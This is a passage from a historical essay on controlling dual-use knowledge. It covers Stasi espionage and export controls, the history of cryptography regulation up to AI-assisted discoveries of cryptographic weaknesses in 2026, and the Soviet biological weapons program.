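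Glitz and Meyersson's main source was a database kept by the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989. Each entry gave the date, the source's code name and some keywords. According to a 2017 version of their study, they assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics. They then compared the flow of information with each industry's *total factor productivity*, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

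Let G be the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in an industry. The study estimates the change in G over the next three years as

ΔG = ρ(S/Y) + ηP − θG + industry and year effects

S is the number of items the Stasi received over the previous three years, and Y is the industry's output in East Germany in millions of euros. P is the difference between the two sides in patent applications relative to output, a rough measure of each side's own research. The −θG term allows for the tendency of industries that are far behind to catch up. The industry effects absorb lasting differences between industries, and the year effects absorb events that affected all industries in a given year.

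The 2017 estimate of ρ, the change in the productivity gap between East and West Germany associated with one more item of information per million euros of output, was −0.049. A one-standard-deviation increase in the information flow, or 1.4 items per million euros, was therefore associated with a gap about 6.9 percentage points smaller. In the final version the figure is 7.3 points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022).

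The estimated effect of Stasi espionage could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis twice, first using only the differences in information flow that came from where informants already worked in 1970, then only those that arose when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects, though the differences were not statistically significant. They also found that Stasi information was not associated with similar gains in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it. These checks make a real effect likely, but the study covers only 16 industries and relies on reconstructed East German statistics.

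The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 version put West German productivity in 1989 at 2.89 times East Germany's, so East Germany was at about 35% of the Western level, and a 13.3% reduction would lower that to 30%. But the 2017 version estimated a much smaller loss, which would raise the ratio only from 2.89 to about 2.95. The estimated effect of a typical increase in information hardly changed between versions, so the total seems to depend heavily on how the researchers add up the effects over time and across industries.

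### A few good secrets, and the microchip program

Most of the gain came from a relatively small number of high-quality items. This is plausible because much of what spies collect is trivial, out of date or useless on its own. Half of the nearly 3,000 informants in the database supplied no more than four items each, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. The benefits were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. These industries were more likely to have the engineers, equipment and tacit knowledge needed to use documents that left much unexplained.

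Electronics was the Stasi's main target and one of the East German industries furthest behind the West. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi already had a branch office at the company. In 1988 a source called "Zelter" supplied information on making complex circuits and a finished memory chip, and another called "Joker" supplied manufacturing technology. East Germany produced its own sample chips that year but never mass-produced them.

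A finished chip showed East German engineers what they had to make, but mass production also required pure materials, workers who could find the cause of defects, and precise equipment, much of which CoCom restricted. Since Western companies were already making the chip, even a perfect copy would have left East Germany behind. According to the 2017 version of the study, West German productivity in computers and electronics was about five times East Germany's in 1989, and would have been more than six and a half times East Germany's without the spying.

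Espionage may also have weakened East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that the spying program failed because espionage required secrecy while science needed openness, and because the state put ever more money into theft. Glitz and Meyersson also find that stolen information tended to replace domestic research, but they consider the program a success overall. Both judgments could be right if spying was a cheap way to slow East Germany's decline but a poor way to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson see the spying as largely a response to the Western embargo, which suggests that export controls created some of the demand for the secrets the West then had to protect.

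### What the controls cost the West

The best-known estimate of the American cost comes from Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which he prepared for the National Academies' 1987 study. He put the direct cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs:

| Cost in 1985 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to other Western countries | 5.9 |
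| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Administration by companies | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Sales lost when the government denied licenses | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Most of the loss came from trade with friendly countries. American companies needed licenses for many exports to the West, in case the goods ended up in the Soviet bloc, and some customers switched to suppliers that faced fewer rules. Finan estimated that 97% of licensed sales went to Western destinations and 94% involved goods below the highest level of military importance. An American customs officer abroad told the panel that his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

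Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Finan considered his figure conservative because it left out long-term effects and many indirect costs. But he counted some of the profits from lost sales separately, and a lost sale is not entirely a loss to the economy because the workers and factories can often produce something else. The figure is therefore better evidence of where the burden fell than of its exact size.

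A 1985 Defense Department study estimated that approving 79 important license applications that the government had refused would have saved the Soviets $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and forced NATO to spend about as much to compensate. The National Academies' panel was skeptical because the study did not account for whether the Soviets could have obtained the goods elsewhere or made use of them. The panel still supported controls on the most important technologies. The 79 cases came from about 2,000 applications, which suggests that a much shorter list of controlled goods could have kept most of the benefit at a lower cost.

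Scientists also faced restrictions. In 1982 Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that the Soviets were exploiting scientific exchanges to gather military information. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined the problem that year. FAS's *Dale Corson* (2012) recalls that the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. On this view, the United States would be safer if its researchers stayed ahead than if it hid their work, because secrecy would slow American scientists as well as Soviet ones.

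President Reagan largely adopted this approach for basic research. His National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, stated that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defined fundamental research as work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the work. The directive protected open publication at universities but left controls on equipment and industrial know-how in place.

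### Why Soviet computing fell behind

According to Weiss, Soviet computers and microelectronics in the 1970s were more than ten years behind Western ones. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, put the lag at 15 years and called the lack of a Soviet-built supercomputer the clearest sign of it. Weiss attributes the lag partly to President Nixon's 1974 decision to bar exports of the most powerful computers. Few countries could make supercomputers, Line X never obtained a design for one, and Soviet scientists could not build one themselves, so the controls probably caused a real delay for these machines.

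Export controls are a weaker explanation for the general Soviet lag. Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products, and their factories were badly organized and had poor quality control. Buying more from the West would not have fixed these problems, and the Soviet Union was short of foreign currency for such purchases anyway. When Soviet officials invited one Western company to build a computer in Sverdlovsk, an executive said that the bureaucracy and the difficulty of installing machines in the provinces would have put him off even without CoCom's controls.

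East Germany's electronics industry also remained far behind the West's, even though the country had a better reputation for manufacturing than most of the Soviet bloc and a huge supply of stolen information. The embargo contributed to this by restricting equipment, so the case cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from that of the Soviet economic system. The National Academies' panel concluded that controls made Western technology slower and more expensive to acquire but rarely stopped the Soviets altogether. It could not say how much this had delayed Soviet weapons. On this evidence, the controls widened a gap that the Soviet economic system had created.

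### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it ended in the spring of 1994. Its successor, according to UIA's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Strategic Export Controls (CoCom)*, was the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments agreed on it in 1995. Russia joined at the start, and the arrangement does not target any particular country.

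Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which include some encryption software, and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. Each government decides for itself what to license. No member can veto another's sale, as any CoCom member could, so a company that one government turns down may lose the order to a competitor in another member state. Changes to the lists still require consensus. Russia can therefore block new controls on technology that other members want to deny it, and the United States has built its controls on advanced AI chips mainly outside the arrangement.

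## Cryptography: how governments lost a monopoly on knowledge

Cryptography, the science of protecting messages, was harder to control than the machine tools that CoCom's members tried to stop at borders. It consists largely of mathematics, which a capable person can work out alone and print in a book. Until the 1970s governments did nearly all the advanced work and kept it secret. The leading American body was the National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952. It had two jobs that often conflicted, reading foreign governments' messages and protecting American ones.

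### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret number, can read it. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion.

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and a city's electrical grid among the things cryptography protects. Banks and armies need the same mathematics because a cipher works on digits, whether they stand for a payment or an order to attack. A government therefore cannot publish a strong cipher for its own banks without giving foreign armies the same protection. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, cryptography is both indistinguishable and highly integrated.

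In older encryption systems, the sender and receiver shared one key and had to deliver it safely beforehand. A group of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to talk privately. Armies could deliver keys by courier, but a shop cannot do that for every new customer.

*Public-key cryptography* solves this problem by giving each person two related keys. The owner publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, which decrypts it. The best-known version, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. A toy example uses 3 and 11:

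1. The owner publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3.
2. To send the number 4, a sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The owner raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the private exponent, which is the number that, when multiplied by the public exponent, 3, and divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, leaves a remainder of 1. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits, and no published method can recover them from their product in practical time on an ordinary computer. The owner can also use the private key to produce a *digital signature*, which others check with the public key, so a bank can confirm that a payment order came from its customer.

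A later family, *elliptic-curve cryptography*, replaces ordinary multiplication with a calculation on the points of a curve. It needs shorter keys. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives roughly the same protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

### Discovered twice

James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he could not find a practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one that was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could hear. GCHQ classified all of it, told the NSA, and made little use of it, partly because computers were slow at the time.

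Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University knew nothing of this. In November 1976 they published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which set out the public-key idea, digital signatures, and the key-agreement method that Williamson had found. Ralph Merkle, then a student, had reached similar ideas independently. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the RSA system, named after their initials.

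GCHQ did not reveal its part in inventing public-key cryptography until December 1997, a few weeks after James Ellis died. British secrecy hid the discoverers for more than two decades, but it hid the discovery for only about three or four years. Outsiders who had a commercial problem, and computers to solve it with, arrived at the same mathematics without any leak. They also built an industry on it, which GCHQ had not tried to do.

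### A standard with a short key

The NSA first tried to limit the strength of civilian encryption. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited designs for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the NSA advised on it. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. The cipher took effect in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

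Diffie and Hellman estimated that year that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day. That was too expensive for most criminals, but not for an intelligence agency. IBM and the NSA also declined to explain how they had chosen the tables of numbers central to the cipher, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

The tables turned out to strengthen DES. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM later explained that the designers had known of the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, they had kept quiet because explaining the tables would have taught other countries the method. This was one of the better results for secrecy in the history of cryptography, since it kept a valuable technique out of print for about 16 years. But outsiders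 could not tell where the NSA had helped the cipher and where it had harmed it, so they distrusted all of its involvement.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST chose DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open international competition that two Belgians won. Outsiders still do not know whether the NSA ever built a machine like the one Diffie and Hellman described, so they cannot say what the agency gained from the short key.

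### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

After public-key cryptography appeared, some officials tried to stop researchers from publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that discussing cryptography at an international meeting might break export law. Hellman spoke at the meeting anyway. He presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than students.

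In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, using a power like the one it had used on thousands of wartime patents. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who hoped to sell it cheaply to the public. Davida's university protested and newspapers took up both cases, so the orders drew more attention to the inventions than the patents would have. The government withdrew the orders within months.

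Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. He gave a rare public speech in 1979, and the American Council on Education set up a study group with NSA participation. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Gregory Breit's similar scheme for fission papers had succeeded in 1940, when journal editors supported it, Europe was at war, and the field was small enough for one committee to monitor. Cryptographers, by contrast, had already published their central ideas and had customers waiting. In 1989 Xerox submitted two cipher designs by Merkle, who now worked there. The NSA asked the company not to publish them, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer who had a copy passed it to the activist John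 Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review placed little burden on researchers and preserved some goodwill, but it could hold back a paper only if everyone who had read it cooperated.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

Export controls were more effective. American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to sell it abroad from the State Department, which took the NSA's advice. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Finding a DES key takes 65,536 times as much work as finding a 40-bit key. Some companies produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, while others sold the weak one to all their customers.

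In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers. The US export rules were also hard to defend in court or in public. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a disk containing the same programs. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

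The controls still had an effect. Foreigners could find strong encryption if they looked for it, but most people used whatever came with their software, which in the 1990s was often weak. To an agency that collected communications in bulk, this weak default encryption mattered more than the few targets who protected themselves.

In 1993 the Clinton administration offered strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, but the administration persuaded the company to use the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a unique key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves of that chip's key and use them with the data field to recover the key for the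 call.

The government kept the cipher secret, so buyers had to take its strength on trust. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field. An attacker could forge a field that the receiving chip would accept after an average of 65,536 attempts, which took about 42 minutes. Two people could then use the NSA's strong cipher while locking out investigators.

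Blaze's discovery embarrassed the program, but weak demand for the chip was a bigger problem. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the United States government held, and criminals could use something else. The government bought several thousand of the telephones itself, but hardly anyone else wanted them, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

### Why the controls fell

Online commerce gave the software industry a strong case against export controls on encryption. A foreign customer sending a credit card number to an American shop needed the same encryption as an American customer, and weak export products made both less safe. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to law enforcement and intelligence. Thirteen of its 16 members had received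 classified briefings, which made it harder to dismiss them as uninformed. The committee recommended relaxing export controls gradually but keeping some of them.

Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. US export controls could no longer keep such products from foreign governments, and mostly stopped American companies from selling them abroad.

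The third pressure came from the courts. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a license. His lawyers argued that source code, the text of a program, is speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, ruling two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The ruling therefore never became a binding precedent, though it did show officials that they might lose.

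President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and lifted most controls on published source code. Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad for much of the 1990s but did not keep the knowledge in America.

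### Weak keys that outlived the policy

Web servers built in the 1990s had to support the short keys of the export versions, and many still supported them long after the rules had gone. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could change its opening message to request a 512-bit export-grade RSA key. Servers that still supported such keys sent one, and some browsers accepted it even though they had not requested it.

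Breaking a key of that length took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Servers often used the same key for many connections, so an attacker had to break it only once. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's key-agreement method. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

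The policy was based on the assumption that weak encryption would stay abroad. But that encryption ended up in software that Americans also used, and it exposed them 15 years after the government had stopped requiring it.

### The numbers nobody could explain

Secrecy also made people doubt sound encryption. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve came from a *seed*, an arbitrary starting number that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had searched for seeds that produced curves it could break. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

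Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. The AI company's researchers found this with its model, Claude. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, rewrote the procedure and got the same numbers. The favored story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, dates from 16 August 1997.

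*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) argues against a backdoor by counting the seeds the agency could have chosen from. Bernstein, who had sued over Snuffle, and his colleague Tanja Lange had described how the agency might have planted a weakness if it could choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, so allowing 16 candidates for each second gives only 2³⁰ choices, about a trillion times too few. Nobody knows why about half the valid seeds never appeared in the standard.

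The NSA gained nothing visible from its silence. Valsorda says practitioners had no serious worries about the curves, so the silence mainly hurt public confidence. Poor records were also partly to blame, and the employee who wrote the code had forgotten the details by the time people asked.

### Reviewing the lattice results

Large quantum computers, which do not yet exist, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST has therefore standardized replacements, known as *post-quantum cryptography*. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM.

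AI models have made cryptographic systems easier to test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic's next results concerned lattices more broadly, and the company gave them to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing.

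The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results on 16 November and published its opinion on 30 November, the day Anthropic released all four papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identifies the main result as a quantum attack that gets harder much more slowly than experts expected as one part of the lattice structure gets larger. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that part at a fixed size and gain strength by adding more copies of it. Against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Known attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical.

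The other papers supported the security of lattice systems, especially those with less internal structure. CIRG expected others to improve the attack and could not tell whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine systems based on different mathematics.

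This review was gentler than the one the NSA had sought in 1981. The reviewers helped readers judge the results, and the papers appeared in full two weeks later. But news of the delay leaked, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumors grew throughout those two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Publishing the papers stopped the RSA rumor for about two days.

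### Weaknesses the public cannot see

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. The same day the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum standards faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA also told them to find and remove several methods not currently approved for those networks, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods.

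The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished these discoveries from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". British officials had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said the public should generally not worry about bank accounts.

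On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. They also opposed slowing such research because American laboratories are not the only ones doing it.

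The official silence led to guesses, as the missing physics papers had in 1942. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of them. Valsorda inferred from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance that there was an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken P-256, though cryptographers often call a system broken when it is only weaker than its designers intended. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had confirmed which standards were affected, or how badly.

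Soghoian objects that NIST, which sets civilian standards, said very little, while the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. That leaves much of the explaining to the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" does not settle this, because he was speaking for a British agency that had heard of the discovery from the NSA.

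The case for withholding the method is stronger than it was in 1978. Davida's cipher device threatened only the NSA's ability to listen, whereas publishing an attack on encryption in use could expose everyone who relies on it, and replacing that encryption takes years. Naming only the affected systems would give attackers a hint, but many of them have already guessed, and it would help owners decide what to replace first. Soghoian fears that without that guidance, owners would rush into a costly upgrade that could itself knock important systems offline.

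Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so others may well find them too. GCHQ's lead over outside researchers in the 1970s lasted three or four years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government's most important systems until 2030 to replace the encryption that protects their keys and until 2031 to replace digital signatures. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

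## Biological and chemical weapons: one treaty without inspection and one with it

A few skilled people with ordinary equipment can do important work on biological weapons, as they can on ciphers. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded the largest biological weapons program in history. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons provided for inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

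### Why biology is hard to police

Vaccine makers and weapons makers both grow dangerous microbes, using much the same equipment, training and safety precautions. A government that wants to defend its people against a biological attack also has good reason to study the diseases it fears. An inspector may therefore find nothing in a laboratory that reveals its purpose.

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium by weight. Measuring stocks is much less useful for microbes, because a laboratory can grow a small, legal sample into a large stock. Outbreaks also occur naturally, so a government can attribute an accidental release to natural causes.

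Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to police because armies have needed them by the ton, and producing that much takes industrial plants and raw materials that leave sales records. But many of those plants and materials also have ordinary industrial uses.

### The 1972 convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons that July. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions.

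The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and does not list forbidden organisms. This wording covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made, but it makes the legality of a stock depend on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely see.

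A member that suspects another can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) describes two such meetings. Cuba called one in 1997 after accusing the United States of dropping insect pests from a plane. Russia called another in 2022, claiming that the United States and Ukraine were breaking the treaty in Ukrainian laboratories. UN disarmament officials said they had no indication of this. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, only China voted with it. But the convention has no inspectors, so it offered no routine way to clear the accused.

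### The Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons program that dated from 1928. By Leitenberg's count, the program had 40 to 50 research and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

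The Soviet Union divided its biological weapons work among the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and a new, nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Biopreparat made the program look respectable and recruited scientists who might not have worked for the army.

Some of those scientists wanted the program as a way to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the field. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov with persuading the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give "full support" to one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure that the remark is genuine, but several former weapons scientists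 thought Ovchinnikov cared more about influence and research money than about weapons. In this case a military program helped civilian science, the reverse of the usual worry about dual-use technology, which is that civilian research will help the military.

The purpose of the Soviet weapons remains unclear. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and inferred that Europe and China were the likely targets. But most of the officers who planned the program have never spoken about it, and Russia has kept the records closed.

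### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but the convention gave them no way to check.

In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official explanation in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed for an independent inquiry, and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the government had compiled to pay compensation.

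Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used this material to map the probable daytime locations of 66 victims, including some survivors, during the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 km away.

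The victims included five reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes that began on 2 April at an army base in the strip. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern, so Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air on 2 April.

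The study is a rare case of outsiders establishing a violation from public evidence, but it came 13 years too late to help the victims. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, though knowing might have helped them save more lives.

### What Moscow believed about the United States

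Many people in the Soviet program thought the Americans were cheating too. Zilinskas reports that scientists had to attend KGB briefings where officers told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could argue that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, as they knew their own government would have done.

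American intelligence had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret program was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) points out that there is no good way to withdraw disinformation, because a rival has little reason to believe the correction.

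Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the program. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that a false belief about American anthrax production may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

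These views are compatible if the false reports influenced what the Soviets made but not whether they cheated. The timing also allows for some influence, since the messages stopped only months before the leadership approved the expansion. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about a decision made in 1971. The deception most likely strengthened a suspicion that Ovchinnikov and his military allies already found useful. Soviet spies never found an American program after 1971, but that did not persuade Moscow that none existed.

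### Defectors and failed visits

Western governments had suspected a Soviet program for years, but they learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in late 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew of the program but denied it existed.

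He did agree to let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Negotiations over the terms gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The hosts closed some rooms on the pretext of quarantine and explained away test chambers as equipment for agricultural research.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw the derelict remains of the program that Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States was keeping them in reserve. But by his own account, one member, Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, was convinced by the trip that the Americans had stopped. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet program in more detail than Pasechnik could.

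Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to mutual visits, first to civilian sites and later to military ones. The British government told Parliament that British and American experts had visited four Russian facilities under this agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). They found signs of past weapons work but never got into the military laboratories. Talks on access to them ended in 1996.

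Russia had insisted on equal treatment, which shifted attention away from its own violations. In February 1994 its inspectors visited two US plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let the inspectors in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The visits probably revealed nothing of commercial value, but they alarmed the American drug industry and turned it against biological inspections.

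Foreign funding gave outsiders more access than the agreement did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, which gave foreigners regular access to them. As of 2014, the three main defense ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not tell whether weapons work continued there.

### The chemical treaty and managed access

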